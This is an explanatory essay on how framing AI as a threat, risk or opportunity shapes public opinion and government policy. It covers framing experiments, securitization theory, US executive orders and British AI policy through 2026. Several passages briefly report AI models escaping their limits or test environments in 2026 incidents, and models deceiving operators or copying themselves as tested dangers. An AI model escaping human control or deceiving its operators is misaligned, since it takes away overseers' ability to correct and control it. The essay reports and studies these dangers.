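In 2019, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reported an experiment on how Americans respond to different accounts of rivalry over AI. GovAI, a research group then at the University of Oxford, told all 2,000 respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents also read one of three short articles. One quoted a senior American security official on the need to invest heavily and stay ahead. The other two warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic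 war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some US advantages. Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article and the one appealing to common humanity had little effect.

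The two articles about war gave the same warning in different terms, so comparing them comes unusually close to testing the effect of description alone. But the articles also had different speakers, so Musk's reputation could explain the gap in responses, as could chance. Because the control group also read about an arms race, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the race label. Answers to the two policy questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many respondents did not think they had to choose between the policies.

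A much smaller test, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, recruited 42 people through a chat channel connected to the online forum LessWrong. About half first imagined that they were the American president and that China had just made an AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Imagining this scenario may have raised the estimates, but so few people from one online community are very weak evidence about how governments would react.

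Recent polls show why the word "race" is hard to classify as a threat. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. People who knew more about AI thought leadership more important, but they were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND suggests that many Americans see leadership as a way to seize an opportunity. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when told that the country might lose its lead as a result. A person can hold both views by thinking leadership important but safety more so. Neither poll randomly varied its wording.

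*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. One possible explanation is that some people who call AI risky mean that it is powerful, and want their own army to have it. The study measured opinions without giving people different descriptions of AI, so it can't show that an alarming description would increase support for military AI.

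### How national security practitioners see AI

These tests of the race label studied members of the public. The best recent source on the views of people closer to government decisions is a survey, not an experiment. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, questioned 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Of the respondents, 87% had worked or were working for the US government, with a median of ten years' experience.

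Among respondents, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries as one of the top three threats from advanced AI to national security. Automated disinformation came next, at 51%, followed by security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI, both at 39%. Respondents also saw large opportunities, especially in cybersecurity and intelligence. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect and correct an AI agent that exceeded its limits, and 48% thought it depended entirely on implementation.

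Many of these practitioners therefore see both a large danger and a large gain, a combination associated with bolder action among the German chief executives in Plambeck and Weber's study. But they have little confidence in their institutions' readiness, and they named speed of response, legal frameworks and coordination as the main gaps in defense. That seems closer to a lack of control, which threat-rigidity theory associates with familiar responses. The survey can't show whether bolder action or familiar responses will prevail, because it recorded practitioners' beliefs but not their decisions.

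The most quoted result also shows how a description can change the way a number is understood. Among those who answered both questions, 61% estimated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. In their discussion, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their limit, but the 61% includes anyone whose estimate only equaled it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, keeps the words "at or above" but has a more alarming title. Respondents volunteered to answer more than 70 questions about AI, so they may be more concerned than their colleagues.

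Company leaders sound more hopeful than the practitioners. *AI's Reality Check* (Groysberg and Abbott, 2026) reports that the 240 corporate executives surveyed in June 2025 mostly saw AI as an opportunity, though most of their firms were still running pilot projects. The two groups may differ because executives sell products while practitioners look for enemies. There were also ten eventful months between the two surveys. The practitioners answered before OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, the first of several incidents that summer in which AI models broke out of the limits set for them. Repeating the survey now would show how a real danger changed their views, rather than how wording affects them.

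### What the experiments measured

The main experiments on descriptions of AI cover concern, engagement, intentions and support for policy.

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Headlines on existential risk, present harm or benefits | Ratings of concern |
| Schiff and Schiff | About 7,300 state legislators | Story or expert information; economic or ethical subject | Clicks and webinar sign-ups |
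| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Six themes of warning | Relative power to prompt action |
| Merritt and colleagues | 1,995 managers | Evidence on productivity or lost jobs | Plans for AI and staffing |
| GovAI | 2,000 Americans | Three accounts of rivalry with China | Support for two policies |

None of these experiments counted how many options people considered, recorded whether fewer people made the decision, or tested whether anyone would revise it. Legislators' clicks show a small part of how they gathered information. Managers' willingness to adopt AI resembles a measure of novelty, but three-quarters of the managers already had teams using it every week.

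*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the question of who decides. Its experiment varies the form of regulation, including a choice between government and companies, but not the description of AI. It first asks people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". People who see both great danger and great promise may choose the midpoint, and so may people with no opinion, so the scale does not distinguish between them.

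### The missing experiment

A direct test would give real decision teams the same AI incident, labeled either a threat or an opportunity. Each team should be made up of people who already work together, such as the executives, lawyers and safety researchers who would handle an emergency at an AI company, or the officials who would handle one at a ministry. They could do the exercise during their normal crisis training. The incident might be a model that leaves its test environment and reaches an outside computer system, a kind of failure that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe from the summer of 2026.

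Every team would get the same technical file. Half the teams would also get a cover note calling the incident a threat and warning that the organization could lose control of its systems. The other half would get a note calling it an opportunity to gain better control of them. The same test result could also be worded differently for each group, with one reading that the model left its environment in 30 of 1,000 trials and the other that it stayed inside in 970. The opportunity version must not mention a new safety tool, because teams might then respond to the tool instead of the label.

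Observers who did not know which note a team had received would score its work on the four questions about flexibility. They would count the separate options the team discussed and the documents it opened, and note whether the most senior person decided alone. Other experts would compare the chosen measure with the organization's existing emergency plan to judge how new it was. To test willingness to revise, the organizers would send evidence halfway through that contradicted the first account, and record whether the team changed course.

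The researchers should wait until the end to ask members whether they saw a threat, because asking earlier would suggest the category to them. They should also ask how much control members felt they had, whom they blamed and whether they expected to succeed, because the theory's prediction about closing ranks depends on the answers.

The main obstacle is the number of teams needed. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7 ÷ *d*² teams, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. If the label's effect were 0.5, roughly what Merritt and colleagues found for new facts, each group would need about 63 teams, or 126 in all. Few researchers could recruit that many from AI companies and governments.

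Giving each team two different incidents, one under each label and in random order, would reduce the number of teams needed. If a team's scores on the two exercises had a correlation of 0.5, about 32 teams would be enough, because each would serve as its own comparison. But a team might notice the change of tone in the second exercise or carry over what it learned in the first. An effect much smaller than 0.5 standard deviations would still be hard to detect, and wording alone may well have less influence than Merritt and colleagues' evidence about jobs.

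With more teams, the researchers could also vary the danger. For some teams the model would only read a public web page, and for others it would copy private data. Each incident would be presented under both labels. If the serious incident made teams consult fewer people and the label made no difference, governments that narrow their options after an alarm would be responding to the danger, and softer language would not help them. If the label changed how teams searched when the facts stayed the same, people who warn about AI would have good reason to choose their words carefully. If the label had an effect only in the mild incident, that would suggest wording matters most while the danger is still ambiguous.

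## How a security label changes the powers governments use

Some labels have legal effects, so they can change what a government does even if they don't change how any official thinks. For example, declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat lets a US president restrict trade and investment under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) without a new law from Congress. Treating the same problem as industrial policy does not give the president this power. Scholars of international relations study this effect as securitization, which means presenting an issue as a danger to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified.

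### Who speaks, what is in danger and who must agree

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In a passage quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they describe a move that takes politics "beyond the established rules of the game". President Joe Biden's order of 9 August 2023 limiting American investment in Chinese technology illustrates the four steps.

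First, someone with authority declares a danger. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* compares saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the word performs an action. An official who uses it claims a "special right" for the state to use whatever means are necessary. In *Executive Order 14105* (2023), Biden found that "countries of concern" were following long-term strategies to advance sensitive technologies.

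Second, the speaker names what is in danger, which the theory calls the referent object. Biden named American national security. According to The Independent's *Biden signs order barring US investment in Chinese chips*, he warned of better weapons and codebreaking, and his order covered semiconductors, quantum computing and AI.

Third, an audience has to accept the claim. The 1998 book makes this a condition of success but gives only a vague test for it. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the theory, separates moral support from formal support and cites Tony Blair, who took Britain into the Iraq war in 2003 with Parliament's vote but without public support. Biden needed even less support, because American law lets a president declare an emergency without a vote. Congress, the formal audience, can end an emergency only by passing a resolution that the president may veto, so it consents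 mainly by doing nothing.

Fourth, the government takes exceptional measures, as Biden did when he declared a national emergency and used IEEPA to impose the restrictions. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* reviews the dispute among theorists over whether securitization succeeds only when it leads to emergency action. Biden broke no rules, since Congress had written the law for such cases. Many "exceptional" powers are exceptional only by comparison with the slower procedure a government would otherwise have to follow.

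*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of very capable AI, predicts that the most abstract forms of AI will be the easiest to label a security issue. People who use a chatbot every day can check a warning about it against their own experience. But hardly anyone has experience of a system that plans military campaigns, so most people have little basis for doubting an alarming account of one.

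### Permission and stress

Securitization and threat-rigidity can both lead to a small group making decisions in private. In threat-rigidity, frightened or overloaded people take in less information and move decisions up to senior people. In securitization, leaders gain permission to skip the usual consultation, and they may be calm when they use it. Without an emergency law to invoke, a frightened minister can only speed up the ordinary procedure.

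*High vs. Low AGI* points out that security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic AI programs. Like stress, these powers can narrow the information leaders use. A leader under stress may overlook a scientist's warning, but if the government has classified the subject, the scientist may never see the file and so cannot give the warning. The team training that helped Kamphuis's officer cadets under threat would not help an expert whom the rules exclude.

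A government's response can be both familiar, as one theory predicts, and exceptional, as the other predicts. In practice, governments take their exceptional powers from old statutes, so a measure can depart from normal politics and still be what officials in that ministry always do in an emergency.

It is less clear how the word "security" leads people to grant permission. According to a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, the theory's mechanisms "remain obscure", and it is an open question whether talk of security provokes an emotional response or persuades people with familiar phrases. If it works through emotion, stress and permission are harder to separate than the theories suggest. *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory* (Baele and Thomson, 2017) proposes using experiments to find out when attempts to present an issue as a security threat succeed.

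### Threat, risk and normal politics

A government can call AI dangerous without claiming emergency powers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses a three-way distinction adapted from climate policy research. The table applies this distinction to a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

| Language | What the speaker describes | What it justifies | Possible response to the model |
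|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to something's survival | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | The president classifies the test results and forbids release |
| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | A regulator requires tests before release |
| Normal politics | A problem that people can manage and adjust | Trade-offs with other goods | Legislators weigh the cost of testing against new medicines |

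Threat language in this sense usually identifies an enemy, while risk language describes diffuse dangers that may have no particular actor behind them. Dutton and Jackson's broader definition of threat would cover both. Both kinds of language have drawbacks. Governments can use threat language to expand their own power, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem permanent.

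### What 25 American texts show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organizations and experts, CNN, and the *New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", taking some from the theory and adding others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together.

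In Biden's order of 30 October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, "risk" made up 42.24% of all codings, "regulation" 20.32% and "militarization" 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, militarization made up 10.67% and regulation 3.34%, and the commission mentioned China 696 times. In a 2020 briefing for Congress on AI and national security, militarization made up 43.7%.

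Across all 25 texts, dividing their paired counts by the total for each code shows which words went with which remedies.

| Code | Times used | Alongside "regulation" | Alongside "militarization" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1,135 | 66 (5.8 per 100 uses) | 27 (2.4 per 100) |
| Threat | 383 | 7 (1.8 per 100) | 11 (2.9 per 100) |
| Adversary | 255 | 1 (0.4 per 100) | 18 (7.1 per 100) |

Risk appeared alongside regulation about three times as often as threat did, but the word "threat" was hardly more likely than "risk" to appear with military language. Military language tended to appear with mentions of adversaries, so naming an enemy seems to matter more than sounding alarmed. However, one or two long defense reports could account for much of this pattern, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treated adversaries and urgent calls to action as signs of threat language from the start.

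They suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, so a security commission talks about enemies and the White House about management. They also considered whether the president's party explains the difference, since most of the texts that used threat language came from Donald Trump's first term, but judged the evidence inconclusive. Biden's record counts against a purely partisan explanation, because in January 2025 he justified building AI infrastructure in the United States partly as a way to keep powerful systems from adversaries (Federal Register, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025).

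Discourse analysis of this kind can't show what the words caused. A defense body that writes about enemies and recommends military programs might recommend the same programs in blander prose. The study recorded no policy outcomes and did not compare two versions of one document. A government can also change its vocabulary without taking new powers, as Britain did when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

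### Emergency powers in a risk-worded order

The wording of the October 2023 order largely fails to predict the powers it used. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that could also do serious harm (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the files that contain a model, and the results of tests for dangers such as self-replication or help with biological weapons. The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if its training data were mainly biological sequences.

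Biden based these reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, which critics at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, called a "Cold War–era law". To cover foreigners who rent American computing power to train large models, he relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama had declared in 2015, and let the Commerce Department use IEEPA powers. The order that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded as mostly about risk and regulation therefore rested partly on emergency law.

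They argue that reporting rules like these belong to normal politics, since drug makers and aircraft manufacturers face similar ones. The rules are ordinary in content, but Biden used security powers to impose them. Congress passed the laws that govern medicines and aircraft, and it had passed none requiring such reports from AI developers.

On the four questions, the order was more exploratory than its legal basis suggests. The president acted without Congress, but he told officials to consult companies, academics and civil society. The reporting threshold was a fairly new kind of measure, and the Commerce Department had to update it regularly. The order was also very easy to undo. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

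The August 2023 investment order, which was worded around a threat, stayed in force after Biden left office, unlike the risk-worded order he signed less than twelve weeks later. In August 2025 Trump extended the emergency that the investment order had declared, as the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2025) records. Biden chose the wording of both orders, but their subjects may explain the different outcomes better than the wording does, because both parties wanted to restrict Chinese technology but disagreed about regulating American companies.

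### The same words in other governments

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI texts from 2023 to 2025 from the European Union, the United States and China. They identified terms that appeared within 15 words of one another more often than expected by chance. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In Chinese, where *anquan* means both safety and security, it was "stability". In the networks formed by these associations, the most influential European terms concerned certification, while the most influential Chinese terms concerned generated content and its labeling.

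Guo and Zhang conclude that each government responds to the same talk of danger with the policy tools it already has. This resembles threat-rigidity theory's prediction that institutions will use the response they know best. But part of the contrast between governments comes from the kinds of document compared. The European texts include the AI Act, which regulates products and would mention certification whatever its drafters feared.

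Governments can also centralize power without presenting AI as a threat. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how China's national AI plan justifies central coordination by presenting AI as part of a mission of growth and national renewal. In the West, the article argues, talk of risk spreads authority among separate regulators and slows adoption. The evidence is weak, since it consists of 25 conversations with professionals in three countries. China's state was also highly centralized before it had an AI plan, so the mission language may have changed little. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that every concentration of power results from fear.

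### A danger to one nation or to everyone

Officials who call AI a security matter have to decide whose security they mean. Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritization for claims that a danger threatens something larger than a state, such as humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put the 2023 extinction statement in this category and found that most scientific organizations in their sample used the same kind of language. They class the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* as national threat language because it presents the United States and the "free world" as endangered by China.

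How a state defines the danger affects what counts as protection. If the danger is that a rival will build advanced AI first, a state protects itself by building it sooner. The rival reasons the same way and sees the first state's effort as proof that it was right to worry. If the danger is that nobody can control advanced AI, winning the race gives no protection, and each state has a reason to want the other to slow down, which makes cooperation the natural remedy.

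Security claims made on behalf of humanity face a practical problem because no government represents humanity. Wæver argued that the concept of security refers to the state and has no established tradition in other terms. Nations also have clear rivals, which strengthens their sense of identity. Nathan Sears, whose 2023 dissertation Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on, blames rivalry between great powers for the failure of most earlier attempts to treat global dangers as threats to humanity's security.

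National security talk can even reduce the government's power over companies. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the argument that a country must drop its safety rules to beat its rivals. He identifies three assumptions behind it:

- A lead in AI will last.
- Safety rules slow development considerably.
- Speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away.

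Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A supporter of racing could answer that even a short lead would be decisive if AI greatly speeds up its own development. Abiri also cites companies that found clear rules helpful, though the research he relies on mostly concerns environmental regulation. He shows that officials and companies make the security argument for deregulation, but it is harder to show that the argument persuaded anyone, since companies that dislike regulation would oppose it for other reasons too.

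A national frame does not always lead to a race. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears biological terrorism and makes its developers limit what models can do in biology, which also makes every other country a little safer. The same is true if the United States forces its companies to protect their models from Chinese theft, because terrorists then find them harder to steal too. They add that the United States gave up its biological weapons program for its own security, and that states negotiated a treaty only later. The source of danger a government names therefore matters more than whether it frames the danger as a national one, because a state that fears a pathogen can share its precautions, while one that fears a rival will usually want to keep its advantage.

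### The Manhattan Project comparison

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) judges that nuclear weapons have "won out" among dozens of analogies for AI. People who want international control refer to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, while those who want to win the AI race refer to the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs.

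Gibbons notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to win the race to advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI in science, with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project (Federal Register, 2025). The comparison suited the Energy Department particularly well because its national laboratories grew out of the original project.

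Comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project narrows the options before anyone has compared them. It suggests a single sponsor, a secret program and a finish line, while the arms control model suggests a treaty and inspectors. Both models concentrate authority, and policymakers who start from either one are less likely to think of measures with no counterpart in nuclear weapons policy, such as making developers liable for harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes treating AI as a national security matter, is built around deterrence and nonproliferation, with competitiveness as its third part. Its version of deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", relies on states being able to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects.

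The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is weak in several places. Private companies build advanced AI and sell it to the public, whereas no government released the atomic bomb for general use. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation warns in *Today's AI Threat* that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the "all-or-nothing thinking" of the arms race.

The Manhattan Project also shows how hard an emergency program can be to stop. Many of its scientists joined because they believed they were racing Hitler. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued. In July, 70 scientists petitioned the president not to use the bomb until Japan had had a chance to surrender, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

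Gibbons finds the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and many Americans are uneasy about that. The heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could harm millions of people. Comparing the two raises the question of who should make such decisions, which people tend to treat as settled when they talk of a new Manhattan Project.

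### Speed, authority and money

An official who wants AI developers to report dangerous test results can wait for legislators or use a security power. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers release several generations of models in that time. The best argument for the security label is that it brings speed, authority and money when ordinary politics is too slow to supply them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk management but accept that national security framing can produce swift action. They also think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

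The American cases most clearly support the claim about authority. Biden could require reports in 2023 because the Defense Production Act already existed. In 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But leaders don't always use the authority that a security label could justify. Trump's June 2026 order on AI security asked developers to voluntarily submit models for a 30-day government review before giving them to trusted partners, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order did not require licenses.

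The evidence that a security label makes governments act faster is weaker. Biden declared the investment emergency by signing an order, but the Treasury Department's restrictions took effect only in January 2025, almost 17 months later. Officials first had to define the technologies, consult investors and write rules that courts would uphold. The AI Act took longer, but it covers much more.

The evidence that a security label gives governments more power is weakest for spending. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American national income a year, and the same share today would be more than $100 billion. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, contrasted the Genesis Mission's language with a warning from Arati Prabhakar, formerly Biden's science adviser, that the United States was failing to make public investments in science. The June 2026 order relied on existing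 funds. Gilbert's newspapers spent more once their managers felt threatened, but those managers controlled their own budgets, whereas an American president who declares an emergency still needs Congress to fund the response.

The security label therefore mostly lets a president use powers that already exist, and those powers tend to last. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but the 2015 cyber emergency was still in force when Biden used it for AI eight years later. Because these powers come from law, Congress could tighten their terms, for example by requiring its own vote to extend an emergency. Officials would then have to explain each year what the danger is and whether the measure has reduced it.

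## Britain from 2023 to 2025

British ministers described AI mainly as an opportunity in March 2023, mainly as a danger that November, and as an opportunity again in January 2025. They changed their framing without using the kind of emergency powers Biden used, so the case shows what reframing can do when it brings no new legal authority. The effect of framing is hard to isolate, though, because the technology, the prime minister and the American president also changed during this period.

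### The white paper of March 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its first position in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology white paper dated 29 March 2023. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wanted Britain to become "an AI superpower". She cited satnavs and streaming services as technologies that had once carried risks and now brought large benefits.

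The department proposed five principles, including fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It ruled out a new AI regulator and planned no new law at first. Ministers expected to place a legal duty on regulators later, but promised to drop the idea if the principles worked without one. Donelan called the framework "deliberately designed to be flexible". Central teams were to monitor it, keep a register of risks and advise on changes. More than 130 organizations and individuals had commented on an earlier version, and the department asked for more comments on this one.

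In the white paper, the department also listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, as a "high impact but low probability" risk for a central team to watch. It added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. Officials therefore knew about the danger before alarm over it dominated the rest of the year, but they had given it little weight.

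### The alarm

The white paper gained little attention, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Governing AI for humanity*, and the public debate soon turned to whether AI threatened humanity. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six days before the three men signed the statement on extinction. The meeting covered risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to a Reuters story published by Rappler.

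In the joint statement published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), Sunak still stressed AI's potential to transform humanity for the better. But the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote on the blog Inforrm that claims about an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. On 26 October Sunak announced a permanent body to study the danger, Donelan told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023).

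### Bletchley and the testing institute

Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including China, agreed to identify the risks they shared and study them together.

On the second day the government published the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Donelan's foreword differs sharply from the one she had written seven months earlier. She called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity" and warned that AI could threaten international security, but she insisted that people had made AI and could still direct it. In Dutton and Jackson's terms, she described a possible loss but claimed a good deal of control over it.

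The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test models for four things:

- Whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or obtain a weapon.
- Whether it could harm society, for example through bias or manipulation.
- How well its safeguards held up against attack.
- Whether it might escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

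The department's main argument for a public body was that AI companies ran most tests of advanced models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests for national security dangers also needed secret information that only governments had. But the institute was not a regulator. It would not certify any model as safe or decide whether a company could release one, and companies would share information voluntarily.

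The AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the department kept the search for public-sector uses of AI and the effort to build up British capabilities. This split resembles the arrangement at the newspapers Gilbert studied, where a separate unit could explore with less interference. In its third progress report, the institute said that it had 23 technical researchers, wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing advanced models before their release.

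The alarm did not change the government's approach to regulation. In their reply to comments on the white paper, ministers praised the new institute but kept the white paper's title, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators were still to apply the five principles.

### What Cheung and Ulnicane argue

In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) makes the fullest case that the threat frame mattered. Cheung uses a kind of policy analysis that stresses the role of ideas, and finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Cheung also treats the ability to set the agenda on digital technology as a form of power in itself. The May meeting fits this point, since the three people who briefed the prime minister ran companies that his policy would affect.

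The documents support Cheung's account of a shift, although the government added an institution and left its regulatory plan in place. They give less support to the idea that the frame caused the shift. The perceived crisis and the frame arrived together, after millions of people had tried ChatGPT, and there is no comparison case in which Britain heard the same news in calmer terms.

In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane (2024) examines the Bletchley summit, reports from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the G7's Hiroshima process, which drew up guidance for AI developers. Ulnicane finds that these initiatives treated generative AI mostly as a matter of managing risk and largely neglected what the technology should be for. A few rich countries dominated, and the public had little part in the decisions despite using the technology widely. Ulnicane calls this narrow,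 technical approach a "governance fix".

The guest list for the summit's session on testing supports the criticism. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It does not list China, which had signed the declaration, or any trade union, charity or university.

The institute's agenda was broader than the guest list suggests. It covered bias, privacy and effects on democracy, and its founders suggested setting up a way for the public to report harm from AI systems. Ulnicane studied initiatives from a single period of alarm, so the article can't show whether ministers would have consulted more widely if they had been more hopeful about AI. The 2025 opportunity plan suggests they might not have.

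### The return to opportunity

Labour won the July 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). Within seven months, the government's main statement on AI was Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Besides computing power and data-centre zones, Clifford proposed a National Data Library to open up public data for training AI.

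Critch and Luke point out in *The UK in the AI regulation debate* that Clifford treated light rules as a competitive advantage over "more regulated jurisdictions". Shearer and Davies (2026) object in *Code Dependency* that Labour's approach could strengthen the monopolies of large technology companies and sideline the public benefit. Ulnicane had made a similar complaint about the 2023 initiatives, which framed AI as a threat, so framing it as an opportunity did not solve the problem.

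In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. The statement called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The same month, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers were thus describing the institute's work in terms of threats while presenting AI to investors as an opportunity.

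In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the human rights lawyer Rachovitsa compares the institute's public material before and after it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. "Societal impacts" became "societal resilience", and references to unequal outcomes and public accountability disappeared. Rachovitsa argues that the institute now deals only with security, meaning deliberate attacks, and neglects unintended harm.

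Britain's AI Security Institute still studies the loss of human control over AI, a danger that does not need a hostile person, and its directors centered a warning to the prime minister on it in November 2026. The subjects that received less attention were mainly bias and unfair treatment. The institute's agenda therefore narrowed more under the security label of 2025 than it had during the alarm of 2023, when officials listed harm to society as one of its four areas.

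### The institute and the bill in late 2026

The institute survived both changes of language and a change of prime minister, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026. By October it had over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. But it still depended on the companies' goodwill.

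The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before its release or learn about incidents. It also does not guarantee that a company will act when the institute judges a model less safe than the company does. The MPs listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any power to halt a release.

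The promised bill was the obvious place to fill these gaps, but by early 2025 the government had delayed it indefinitely. Hersey (2025) reported in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* that in December of that year more than 100 lawmakers backed a campaign asking for it. In the autumn of 2026 Narayan argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

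Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports a lawyer's reply that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on copyrighted work without a licence will usually face a lawsuit from the owner, not a ban. A ban on building such models in Britain would not protect people there from models built abroad, where the committee says most leading developers are based.

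Narayan's tone had changed by 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI systems that evade human control, and would look at how to have companies report near misses.

On 30 November Burnham went further, telling MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, though he added that it was not "all doom". The institute's directors had written to him that they were highly uncertain, but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global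 action*, 2026).

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The latest budget had also added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He did not announce a bill on advanced AI.

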